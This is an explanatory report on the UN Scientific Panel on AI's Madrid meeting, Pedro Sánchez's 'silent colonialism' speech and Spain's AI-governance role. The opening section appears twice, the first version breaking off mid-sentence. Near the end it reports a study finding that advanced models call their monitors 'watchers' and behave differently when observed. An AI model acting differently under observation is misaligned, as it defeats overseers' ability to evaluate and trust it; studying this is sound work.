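# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and its first in-person meeting in Madrid, April 2026

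## The panel and its two days in Madrid

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly in February 2026. Their task is to assess, for all the world's governments, what research has established about artificial intelligence. The panel first met in person in April 2026, over two days in Madrid, in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's parliament. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, spoke at the public opening on Wednesday 22 April. The experts spent most of the meeting in private, planning their first report, which was due by early July.

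The date of the second day is less certain. *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2026), published by the prime minister's office, dates the opening to 22 April but gives no closing date. The United Nations' caption to a group photo on the panel's home page gives only the month. IE University in Madrid, which invited members to dinner during their stay, gives no day either. Thursday 23 April is the obvious reading, since it followed the opening day, but this is an inference.

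### From an advisory body to a panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, when generative AI (the kind that produces text and images on request) was spreading fast. Guterres recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* that there were already serious concerns that a few countries and companies held most of the technology's power. The advisory body finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a scientific panel and a forum where every government could discuss AI.

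UN member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted as part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to creating the panel. Costa Rica and Spain jointly led the negotiations to set it up, according to Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026). On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, meaning that no state called for a vote. The resolution created both the panel and the forum, which is called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

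The Global Dialogue is the panel's main audience. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes the Dialogue as a forum for all member states, joined by academics, companies, civil society and the technical community. Governments use it to compare their approaches to AI and look for ways to make their national rules work together. It cannot regulate or enforce anything. Guterres and the member states formally launched it in New York on 25 September 2025. Its first full session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the UN planned the next one for New York in 2027. The panel's job is to give each session an assessment of the evidence, which all countries receive at the same time, whether or not they have AI researchers of their own.

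It is easy to take the panel for a continuation of the advisory body, and the UN has gone to some trouble to separate them. The advisory body was temporary, answered to Guterres and recommended policies. The panel is a standing institution that the General Assembly created, and it assesses science. (Guterres also has a Scientific Advisory Board, an internal group that advises him and other senior UN officials across all the sciences and has no role in the panel.) The change of parent is the more important difference, I[...]

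The text above broke off mid-sentence. The complete section follows and replaces it.

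## The panel and its two days in Madrid

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Their task is to assess, for all the world's governments, what research has established about artificial intelligence. The panel first met in person in Madrid, over two days in April 2026, at the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's parliament. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, spoke at the public opening on 22 April. The experts spent most of the meeting in private, planning their first report, due by early July.

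The second day was probably Thursday 23 April, but that date is inferred from the opening the day before. *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the prime minister's office, La Moncloa, dates the opening to 22 April and gives no closing date. The United Nations' caption to a group photo on the panel's home page gives only the month. IE University, a Madrid university that invited members to dinner during their stay, gives no day either.

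### From an advisory body to a panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, when generative AI (the kind that produces text and images on request) was spreading fast. Guterres recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* that there were already serious concerns that a few countries and companies held the technology's power. The advisory body finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a scientific panel and a forum where every government could discuss AI.

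UN member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted as part of the Pact for the Future, and committed to creating the panel. Costa Rica and Spain jointly steered the negotiations to create it, according to Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026). On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, meaning that no state called for a vote. The resolution set up both the panel and the forum, which the Assembly named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

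The Global Dialogue is the panel's main audience. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel describes the Dialogue as a forum for all member states, joined by academics, companies, civil society and the technical community. Governments use it to compare their approaches to AI and look for ways to make their national rules work together. It has no power to regulate or enforce anything. The UN formally launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and planned the next for New York in 2027. The panel's job is to bring an assessment of the evidence to each session, which all countries receive at the same time, whether or not they have their own AI researchers.

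The panel is a standing institution of the General Assembly that assesses science. It is not a continuation of the advisory body, which was temporary, reported to Guterres and recommended policies. It is also separate from Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, an internal group that advises him and other senior UN officials on all the sciences.

The UN opened applications on 25 September 2025, the day the Global Dialogue launched, and closed them on 31 October. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, about 65 for every seat. The selectors put expertise in AI and related fields first, then considered the mix of disciplines, the balance of regions and of men and women, and the inclusion of candidates from developing countries. They also gave "due consideration" to government nominees. In a press release for the Geneva session, the United Nations (2026) called the process an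 independent review; the FAQ lists the criteria but does not name the reviewers.

Guterres put forward a single list of 40 names. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, dates the announcement to 4 February 2026 and gives the members' term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The General Assembly appointed everyone on the list, though this time the vote was contested.

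The new members first met online on 3 March and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Guterres joined the call. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, he told the members they had a few months to settle their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment. The Madrid meeting took place seven weeks into that schedule.

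The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and filled its seats almost six months later, in February 2026. Accounts of the Madrid meeting often misdate the panel's creation. Two IE University articles give the date as February 2026, while *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain at the opening* (Sánchez, 2026) places it in 2024, the same year as the Compact.

The other common mistake is to call Madrid the panel's first meeting. La Moncloa did so in its headlines, although Sánchez spoke of a first "in-person" meeting. UN News' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'* (2026) had already called the online session in March the "inaugural meeting". The difference affects how much can be credited to the Madrid meeting, because the panel already had its co-chairs and a deadline by 22 April.

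### The forty members

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, drawn from all five UN regional groups. No more than two members may share a nationality. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 members each come from a different country, including Burkina Faso, Iran, Israel, Russia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United Nations' *Panel Members* list therefore covers 37 countries, as does IISD's list from February.

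Ressa gave a different figure, "40 people from 33 countries", when she and Bengio briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Software produced that transcript, and it contains clear errors, including one instance of "Mr. Banjo" for Bengio. The published list is the better authority, since the 33 may be Ressa's mistake or the software's, or she may have been counting something other than nationality.

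The panel's members have 37 nationalities but come from fewer national research communities, because some work abroad. Two members are listed as American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, both at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon. Switzerland has no national on the panel, but two members work at ETH Zürich. Rita Orji, the Nigerian member, holds a research chair in Canada. The rule allows this because it limits how many members share a nationality, not how many work in the same country. A researcher who has moved abroad may also know both countries well.

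Most members are computer scientists, but Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights online, Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology, and Bilal Mateen trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at PATH. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist from Türkiye, measures radiation in space and uses AI models to analyse it. Leslie Teo leads the development of an open language model for Southeast Asia and was once chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

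Several members work for companies that build or sell AI. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Spain's member, Román Orús, is a physics professor and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. No member is from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some members have official roles at home. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. All 40 serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

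### What the panel may and may not do

The panel's only fixed duty is to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. It may also publish thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single issue, whenever it thinks one necessary. It may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups, and consult outside experts informally.

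The panel's members gather and analyse existing research for the report, but do not run experiments for it. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it should help governments make decisions without telling them what to decide. The panel does not set rules or enforce standards.

The panel's remit also excludes military uses of AI. This is a large exclusion, and speakers at the panel's own ceremonies have still raised war and security. Guterres told the members in March that AI would shape peace and security, and Sánchez said in Madrid that the same technology saves lives in hospitals and ends them in wars not far from Spain.

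A secretariat handles the panel's logistics and provides other support on request. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates it, with staff from his office, UNESCO and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN official reviews or approves the findings.

### The programme in Madrid

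Shortly before the meeting, UN News interviewed panel member Mennatallah El-Assady about the work ahead (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026, *Putting humans at the centre*). El-Assady, an Egyptian computer scientist at ETH Zürich, studies how people and AI systems can work together. She wanted to know when a decision needs human expertise and when a machine can make it. She also argued for public infrastructure that would let anyone develop AI, models that cover more cultures and languages, and watermarks on AI-generated content. The interview shows how wide the agenda still was, with the report less than three months away. Some of her suggestions were policy proposals, which the panel as a body may not make.

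The opening was held in the Constitutional Room, which Sánchez called one of the most important spaces in the Congress. He said his government had deliberately chosen the seat of national sovereignty because governing AI calls for an alliance of parliaments and governments with companies and scientists. Francina Armengol, the Speaker of the Congress, was the formal host, and Guterres took part by video link. The foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, and the digital transformation minister, Óscar López, also attended. Albares sits with Sánchez and Armengol in the official photographs in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez inaugurates the first meeting of the United Nations Panel* (2026).

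Sánchez's speech is also the best guide to who else spoke, since he repeatedly referred to earlier speakers. Armengol had given examples of past technologies that did harm as well as good. "María", whom he identified only by her first name, had called social networks a "failed State". She was almost certainly Ressa, who has campaigned for years on the integrity of information online. A representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela had pointed out that the European Union has just 5% of the world's computing capacity for AI. No panel member holds a post at that university, so the speaker was probably a guest. The audience had also watched a video about Spain's AI programmes. Sánchez spoke after all of them, and he accused a handful of companies of "silent colonialism" and regretted that the meeting would probably not make the headlines.

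The panel then met without an audience. Bengio briefly described these sessions to the General Assembly in June, calling the meeting a "retreat". He said the members discussed the structure and scope of their report, and that the idea of a small editorial group came out of their conversations. He judged the retreat "an unequivocal success", but he also asked governments to keep paying for such meetings, which is a reason to treat his verdict with some care. His details about the editorial group are easier to rely on, since the other members had worked with it every week and could have contradicted him.

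One evening, panel members went to IE Tower, IE University's high-rise in Madrid, for a working dinner and an exchange with the faculty. The rector, Manuel Muñiz, gave a welcome speech. Panel members and professors then discussed public trust, innovation, how to assess the risks of AI, and how the technology may affect society in the long run. Gill also attended and thanked the university for the space. IE University published two articles about the evening, and both quote Muñiz and Gill. Neither reports what any panel member said or how many of the 40 members attended.

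Neither the UN nor the Spanish government seems to have published an agenda, attendance list or minutes for the meeting. Sánchez's references to the remarks of Armengol and Ressa are the main source for what they said. The fullest document from the two days is the speech by Sánchez, who is not a member of the panel. La Moncloa published it in full in Spanish and English.

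## Pedro Sánchez's charge of "silent colonialism"

Most of Sánchez's speech was about power. He told the panel that a handful of American companies were deciding how AI develops, and called this a "silent colonialism" that had reached Europe as well as poorer countries. He backed the charge with figures on market share, computing power and investment, and concluded that the world needs common rules under the United Nations. The figures show a very lopsided industry, although some of them measure less than he suggested. The word "colonialism" is harder to defend, especially for a country like Spain.

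### The argument

Sánchez moved quickly and mixed his points together, but the reasoning has five steps:

1. A few companies decide the course of AI. Societies, parliaments and elected governments do not, and neither does the market.
2. Those companies are all in the United States, which also has most of the world's computing power for AI and attracts most of the private investment.
3. Technology is power, so this is a concentration of power as well as of capacity. He called the result an oligarchy "that only serves its own interests".
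4. It amounts to silent colonialism, which is happening everywhere, Europe included.
5. AI therefore needs common rules, and all nations should take part on an equal footing, through the UN.

He also pointed out that the steam engine drove the industrial revolution but brought child labour, and that nuclear physics opened a new era in science but led to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He said it took scientists, unions, businesses and governments to turn the industrial revolution into well-being. That is a good reason to regulate AI, but it would apply however many companies and countries were building it. It also does not show that the UN should set the rules, since national parliaments passed most of the laws that took children out of factories. A parliament in Madrid has little power over a laboratory in San Francisco, so the case for global rules has to rest on the concentration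 of AI development in one country.

Governments have some hold over AI companies, even if it is small. Sánchez praised the European Union for adopting the first common framework on AI during Spain's presidency of its Council. The EU's AI Act binds any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The US government restricts which countries may buy the most advanced chips. Companies decide what to build, what data to train it on and when to release it, but they have less say over where they may sell it.

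Sánchez also said regulation would struggle without the backing of businesses, and he pointed to the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a forum that Spain launched with the UN, where governments and companies jointly define standards. It is odd to give the companies a hand in writing the standards if they are an oligarchy that serves only itself. But they own the models and employ most of the people who understand them, so governments probably cannot do much without their cooperation. This means the concentration of power also limits what the UN can do about it.

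### Whose phrase it was

In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión*, Sánchez (2026) preceded the phrase "ese colonialismo silencioso" ("that silent colonialism") with "efectivamente" ("indeed"). People talk like this when they take up something the audience has already heard. He did so several times that day and usually named the earlier speaker, but he credited nobody for "silent colonialism".

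The phrase comes directly after the EU's 5% share of computing capacity, a figure Sánchez took from the representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela, so that speaker is the most likely source. The representative may have been Senén Barro, scientific director of CiTIUS, the university's research centre for intelligent technologies. According to CiTIUS, Barro chairs the advisory committee of a new "Ideas Lab" at Spain's AI supervision agency, and a minister announced at an event connected with the lab that Spain would host the panel. These links make Barro's attendance plausible but don't confirm it. Ressa, Armengol and Guterres can't be ruled out as sources without a transcript of the earlier speeches.

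The summary from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, then made the phrase sound more like Sánchez's own. It dropped the word "that" and reported him as saying silent colonialism "is taking place all over the world". He certainly endorsed the idea, whether or not it originated with him.

### Five companies and 60% of the market

Sánchez said that five companies have almost 60% of the world market for generative AI. Neither he nor La Moncloa's summary named the companies or a source, so it is unclear whether "the generative AI market" means chatbot subscriptions, the fees businesses pay to use a model, cloud services, chips, or some total of these. The share depends heavily on the definition. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 40%, 27% and 21% of what businesses spend on access to language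 models. By that measure, three companies have 88% of the market, and Sánchez's figure is far too low.

Even if the 60% is correct, it doesn't show how concentrated the market is. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If five firms have 12% each and hundreds of tiny firms share the rest, the index is about 5 × 12² = 720, which indicates a fairly competitive market. If one firm has 40%, four have 5% each and tiny firms share the rest, it is about 40² + 4 × 5² = 1,700, just below the threshold. Both markets fit Sánchez's sentence. Menlo's figures would have supported his point better, because the shares of its three companies alone give an index of 2,770.

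### Computing power

The next two figures put 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 5% in the EU. These look like shares from a dataset of AI supercomputers maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, describes the dataset and puts the United States at about 75% and China at about 15%. It estimates that the roughly 500 machines in the dataset made up only 10–20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance.

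The panel's preliminary report of July, *Informe preliminar del Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (Naciones Unidas, 2026, Spanish edition), gave the same two shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but only for the 500 most powerful AI supercomputers. If Sánchez's 74% has the same origin, as seems likely, he presented a figure for a sample of very large machines as a share of global capacity. Such a list omits smaller clusters in universities and companies, as well as any large ones that their owners keep secret. Chinese companies have an obvious motive for secrecy, given American export controls. The true American share could well be lower than 74%, though it would take a great many hidden machines to change it substantially.

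Location is also different from control. In the government's English translation, the United States is "home to" 74% of capacity, but in La Moncloa's summary it "controls" that share. Amazon's data centres in Aragón, in north-eastern Spain, are counted as EU capacity if the measure is location. An American company nevertheless owns them and decides who may use them, so Sánchez understated his case on this point.

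Sánchez left China out of this comparison. On the panel's figures, most of the fifth not covered by his 74% and 5% is in China, which has about three times the EU's share. The United States and China together hold 90% of the capacity in that sample. In Madrid he spoke only of private interests, but seven months earlier, at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York, he had said that AI must not be locked up in private interests "ni tampoco en regímenes autoritarios" ("nor in authoritarian regimes either"), according to the text La Moncloa (2025) published.

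### Investment

According to Sánchez, the US private sector invested $286 billion in AI in 2025. He said this was equal to 17% of Spain's gross domestic product, 14 times Europe's investment and 23 times China's. The likely source is the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of statistics. The multiples imply about $20 billion for Europe and $12.4 billion for China.

The comparison with Spain is slightly off, though the error doesn't affect the argument. The International Monetary Fund estimated Spain's 2025 GDP at about $1.9 trillion, which makes $286 billion 15% of GDP, not 17%. His speechwriters may have used GDP for 2024, about $1.72 trillion, or divided the dollar figure by 2025 GDP in euros, about €1.69 trillion.

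The AI Index defines private investment as the money that outside investors put into AI companies, mostly start-ups. It leaves out public money and what companies such as Microsoft, Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue. That corporate spending comes to hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. The figures also miss a good deal of Chinese spending, because Chinese AI depends heavily on large established companies and state-backed funds. The 23-to-1 ratio is therefore a fair comparison of American and Chinese venture capital, but not of the two countries' total spending on AI. A few deals also account for much of the private investment total. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one funding round in 2025, about twice the figure for the whole of Europe.

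Sánchez then asked how much of the $286 billion had gone to "seguridad", a Spanish word that covers both safety and security. He was sure the amount was minuscule but gave no number, so this was a reasonable guess.

### What would make it colonialism

An economist could accept all these figures and still object to the word "colonialism". Market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales, which can happen within one country. Dependence is a relation between countries. The Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos, in *The Structure of Dependence* (1970), used the term for economies whose development is conditioned by the growth of another economy to which they are subject. Colonialism also involves foreign rule. In *Colonialism* (1997), the German historian Jürgen Osterhammel describes a minority of foreign invaders who govern an indigenous majority and make the fundamental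 decisions about its life, in pursuit of interests defined in a distant capital.

No American company governs Spain in Osterhammel's sense, and Sánchez may have chosen the word "silent" to acknowledge that. The closest classical idea is neo-colonialism, which Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, described in a 1965 book of that name. In his account, a neo-colonial state has all the outward signs of sovereignty, but outsiders direct its economy and, through it, its politics. Nkrumah was writing about newly independent African states, whereas Spain once had an empire. A co-chair in Sánchez's audience was from the Philippines, which Spain ruled for more than three centuries.

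Scholars have applied the word "colonialism" to technology for some years, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, describes a "data colonialism". It argues that the basic function of historical colonialism was to appropriate resources on a huge scale, starting with land, and that companies now appropriate human life in a similar way by turning it into data. In the book's account, conquest and killing were the means of the earlier appropriation, and the new one can do without them. Anyone with a phone is subject to it, in London as much as in Lagos, and China is a centre of it alongside the United States. *Colonialismo de Datos*, by Claudio Gutiérrez, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, likens the conduct of companies such as Google and Meta to that of colonial states.

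In *Digital colonialism: US empire and the new imperialism in the Global South* (2019), Michael Kwet argues that American corporations dominate poorer countries because they own the software, hardware and networks those countries run on. His main example is South Africa. Kwet describes a single American empire with victims in the Global South, whereas Couldry and Mejias describe two centres of power with victims everywhere.

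Sánchez's charge draws on both theories. The five companies he blames are all American, which fits Kwet's account, as does his evidence about ownership and money. His claim that Europe is a victim fits Couldry and Mejias much better, but in Madrid he did not mention the extraction of data, which is the basis of their theory. His digital minister, Óscar López, came closer to that idea three weeks later in Barcelona. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, López warned that the Global South could become "una pila y un archivo" (a battery and an archive) that enriches five powerful people, presumably by supplying energy and data.

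The best-known objection to this way of talking comes from Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who argued in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that people who use the word for other good causes avoid that demand. A similar complaint applies to "data colonialism". Without the invasion, the racial hierarchy and the foreign governor, colonialism is reduced to appropriation for profit, which is hard to distinguish from capitalism in general. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonialism came before industrial capitalism and made it possible, and that data extraction may be preparing a new economic order in the same way. But this is a prediction, and it does not help much in deciding whether Spain is a colony now.

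By contrast, Densua Mumford argues in *Data colonialism: compelling and useful, but whither epistemes?* (2022) that the theory pays too little attention to knowledge, specifically to whose ways of understanding the world a technology carries and whose it pushes aside. This argument would apply to AI models, which developers train mostly on English text, but Sánchez did not use it either.

### Three countries

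The word "colonialism" is easier to judge on particular cases. The first is Spain, a rich EU state that buys American cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%, according to the market research company Synergy Research Group. Europe does depend on American providers, and this exposes its data to American law. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from these providers even when it is stored in Europe. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, but the episode alarmed many European governments.

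Even so, Spain makes its own laws, helps to make the EU's, and can fine these companies or stop using them, though switching would be expensive. It has also invited them in. In 2024 Amazon announced €15.7 billion of data centres for Aragón, with the regional government's support. Much of Europe's weakness has domestic causes. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blamed fragmented markets, a shortage of venture capital and heavy regulation. Spain depends on a few companies in a concentrated market, and calling this "colonialism" only adds blame, all of it directed abroad.

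Madagascar is a better fit. Its people are among the poorest in the world, and some of them label data for AI systems, for example by marking objects in images so that a model can learn to recognise them. *The problem with annotation* (2023), by Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli, traces a supply chain from these workers to companies in France, the former colonial power. In Kenya, which is somewhat richer, a 2023 *Time* investigation found that workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, an outsourcing company, $12.50. The poor country supplies cheap labour and raw material, while the rich one makes the product, sells it back and keeps most of the profit.

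This resembles a colonial economy, and in Madagascar it follows a colonial route. Defenders of the industry say that the workers chose these jobs, which often pay more than the alternatives nearby, and that their governments are free to regulate them. The counterargument is that a choice among bad options is weak consent, and that a government which regulates alone may see the work move to a cheaper country. Nkrumah's term seems to fit here. But the buyers in Madagascar's case are European, and Sánchez's account leaves Europe out of the colonisers.

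The last case is a country that adopts Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. For example, Singapore's national programme for a Southeast Asian language model, which panel member Leslie Teo leads, built a version on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 after earlier work with models from Meta and others. Alibaba cannot switch that copy off and does not receive the data that people type into it. This leaves Singapore much less dependent than it would be if it rented an American model.

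Singapore still depends on Alibaba to keep publishing good models, and the chips that run them are usually American designs. A downloaded model may also carry Chinese censorship on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. But it would be strange to call the relationship colonial when Singapore can leave it and keep the models it has already downloaded. The case also weakens Sánchez's second step, because a country with a serious Chinese alternative does not depend on five companies from one place.

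The choice of word matters because each problem calls for a different remedy. Competition law and open standards address concentration. A dependent country needs more suppliers or some capacity of its own. Colonialism ends when the colonised govern themselves, and many would add reparations. In April 2026, the month of the Madrid meeting, a foundation linked to Sánchez's Socialist party published *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general* (Bedia and Arnal, 2026), which keeps to the plainer terms. It treats the concentration of value as a central risk and recommends an open market that new companies can enter. Common UN rules could make AI safer or fairer in other ways, but they would not by themselves give Spain another cloud provider or a Malagasy worker better pay.

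### The nuclear treaty and the "watchers"

Sánchez cited nuclear weapons as proof that governments and scientists can limit a dangerous technology. In the English translation, he then said that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had expired. The treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, was still in force. It took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. They were due to begin a review conference in New York five days after the speech.

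He almost certainly meant New START, the agreement that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, which would explain why he wanted "those nuclear powers" to return to the table. His Spanish phrase, "se ha superado", is vaguer than the translation and means roughly that the world has moved past the treaty. If he meant New START, his example is less comforting than he intended, because the limits on the largest arsenals lasted only as long as both countries agreed to keep them, and other governments could only ask for more. If most of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, common rules will need American consent in much the same way.

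He closed by citing a study by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI. He said it found that advanced models refer to the humans who monitor them as "watchers" in their reasoning, and behave differently when they know they are being observed. That is a fair summary of work the two organisations published in September 2025, although the behaviour appeared in artificial tests that the researchers had designed to provoke it. Playing on the word, Sánchez said the panel should be "leading actors" and not watchers, although its job is to observe and report.

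### Reactions

The phrase "silent colonialism" seems to have drawn little direct response. The argument behind it was already familiar in Spain. In January 2025 Sánchez had attacked a "tech caste" that used its power over social media to control public debate, as The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported. In February 2026 he warned an AI summit in New Delhi about "concentración extrema de poder" (extreme concentration of power), in the text La Moncloa (2026) released. Others on the Spanish left were making similar arguments. *Tecno-oligarcas y nuevas élites* (2026), an editorial in the left-leaning journal Temas para el Debate, warned that digital companies could become too powerful and independent for citizens to remain sovereign, and stressed the gap between the companies' reach and states' power to regulate them.

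There is some public support for Sánchez's conclusion, if not for his language of colonialism. In May, Ara's *77% of citizens demand more regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a survey by two foundations and Red.es, a government agency, in which 77% of people in Spain wanted more regulation of AI. However, Red.es had an interest in the result, and people may want regulation because they worry about jobs or deepfakes, whatever they think of American power.

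Sánchez went further in September. On the 21st he presented a national plan called IA360 and declared that self-regulation does not work, according to Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (2026). The next day he asked for a global alliance for responsible AI, as Mosos Franco reported for the news agency EFE in *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable* (2026). Europa Press' *Sánchez carga contra algoritmos hechos para "esclavizarnos" y sus propietarios* (2026) reports that on the 24th he told students at Harvard that the algorithms behind social media exist to "enslave us". He also called for slower development of AI, according to El Plural's *La charla de Sánchez en Harvard* (2026). This was a change from his position in Madrid, where he had said that holding back innovation was impossible and that governments could only channel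 it.

The conservative press suspected Sánchez of using AI as a diversion. *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA* (Barquin, 2026), on the website Libertad Digital, presented AI as the prime minister's latest refuge. The Harvard students asked him about corruption, Venezuela and the hacking of his phone with the Pegasus spyware, according to *Sánchez responde sobre corrupción, Pegasus y Zapatero a estudiantes de Harvard* (Álvarez Patilla, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster RTVE. AI may well be a more comfortable subject for him than his party's scandals. But his motive does not affect who owns the supercomputers, and he had been making this argument since at least January 2025.

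The US government had already rejected Sánchez's conclusion. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States refused any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control. A defender of the panel can answer that neither it nor the Global Dialogue controls anything. That answer defends the panel well but is less effective as a defence of Sánchez, because he had asked for common rules for everyone.

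In November, Sánchez opened the Ibero-American summit in Madrid by calling for Spain, Portugal and Latin America to respond jointly to AI and to speak with a common voice against powers that ignore international law, according to *Sánchez pide una respuesta iberoamericana ante la Inteligencia Artificial* (Barrionuevo, 2026). Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico, who lead the two largest countries in Latin America, did not attend.

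## Spain's claim to lead on international AI governance

Spain's government describes the country as a leader in AI governance. Óscar López, the digital transformation minister, spoke of "Spain's leadership in the multilateral digital agenda" when he signed a €3 million agreement with the UN in May 2025, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Spain signs agreement with the UN* (2025). A week before the Madrid meeting, he said every international report recognised this leadership, according to La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026).

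Leadership could mean bringing other countries together, steering the text they agree on, making rules at home, or building the technology. Spain did well at steering the UN resolution and making European rules. It is a willing host, though its rivals hold much bigger meetings. It builds very little of the AI its people use.

### Hosting

On 25 September 2025, Sánchez ended his New York speech for the launch of the Global Dialogue by offering to host the panel, which had no members yet. Before making the offer, Sánchez (2025), in *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global*, listed what Spain had already given: its work on the resolution, €3 million and a home for a UN office in Valencia. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Spain repeated the offer in February 2026,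 when the General Assembly appointed the members, and this time specified the first in-person meeting. The matter was probably settled by 19 February, when Sánchez (2026), in *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario*, told an AI summit in New Delhi that Spain looked forward to hosting the panel within months.

Using parliament as the venue implied that the whole country was the host, not just the government. However, Armengol, Albares and López, who took part alongside Sánchez, all belong to his Socialist party.

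The Madrid meeting is a weak test of Spain's power to convene, because the panel's 40 experts had a July deadline and had to meet somewhere. The summit on military AI that Spain hosted in A Coruña in early February 2026 was a harder test. Reuters reported that 85 countries attended but only 35 signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text of the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The drop in support probably owes more to the change of government in Washington than to anything Spain did, but it still suggests that Spain can attract countries to a summit more easily than it can get the largest military powers to sign a declaration.

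### Steering the resolution

Spain has a better claim to have led on resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue. When the General Assembly negotiates a difficult text, its president asks two ambassadors to run the talks, usually one from a rich country and one from a developing country. These co-facilitators consult the delegations, write a first draft, chair meetings where governments go through it line by line, and decide which changes go into the next draft. When they think nobody will block the text, they circulate it with a deadline, and it goes to the Assembly if no government objects in time.

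Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan Valverde, the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, were the co-facilitators. Co-facilitators have some influence, because defending wording already in the draft is easier than inserting new wording. But every government can object, so co-facilitators who push their own country's position soon stop being useful.

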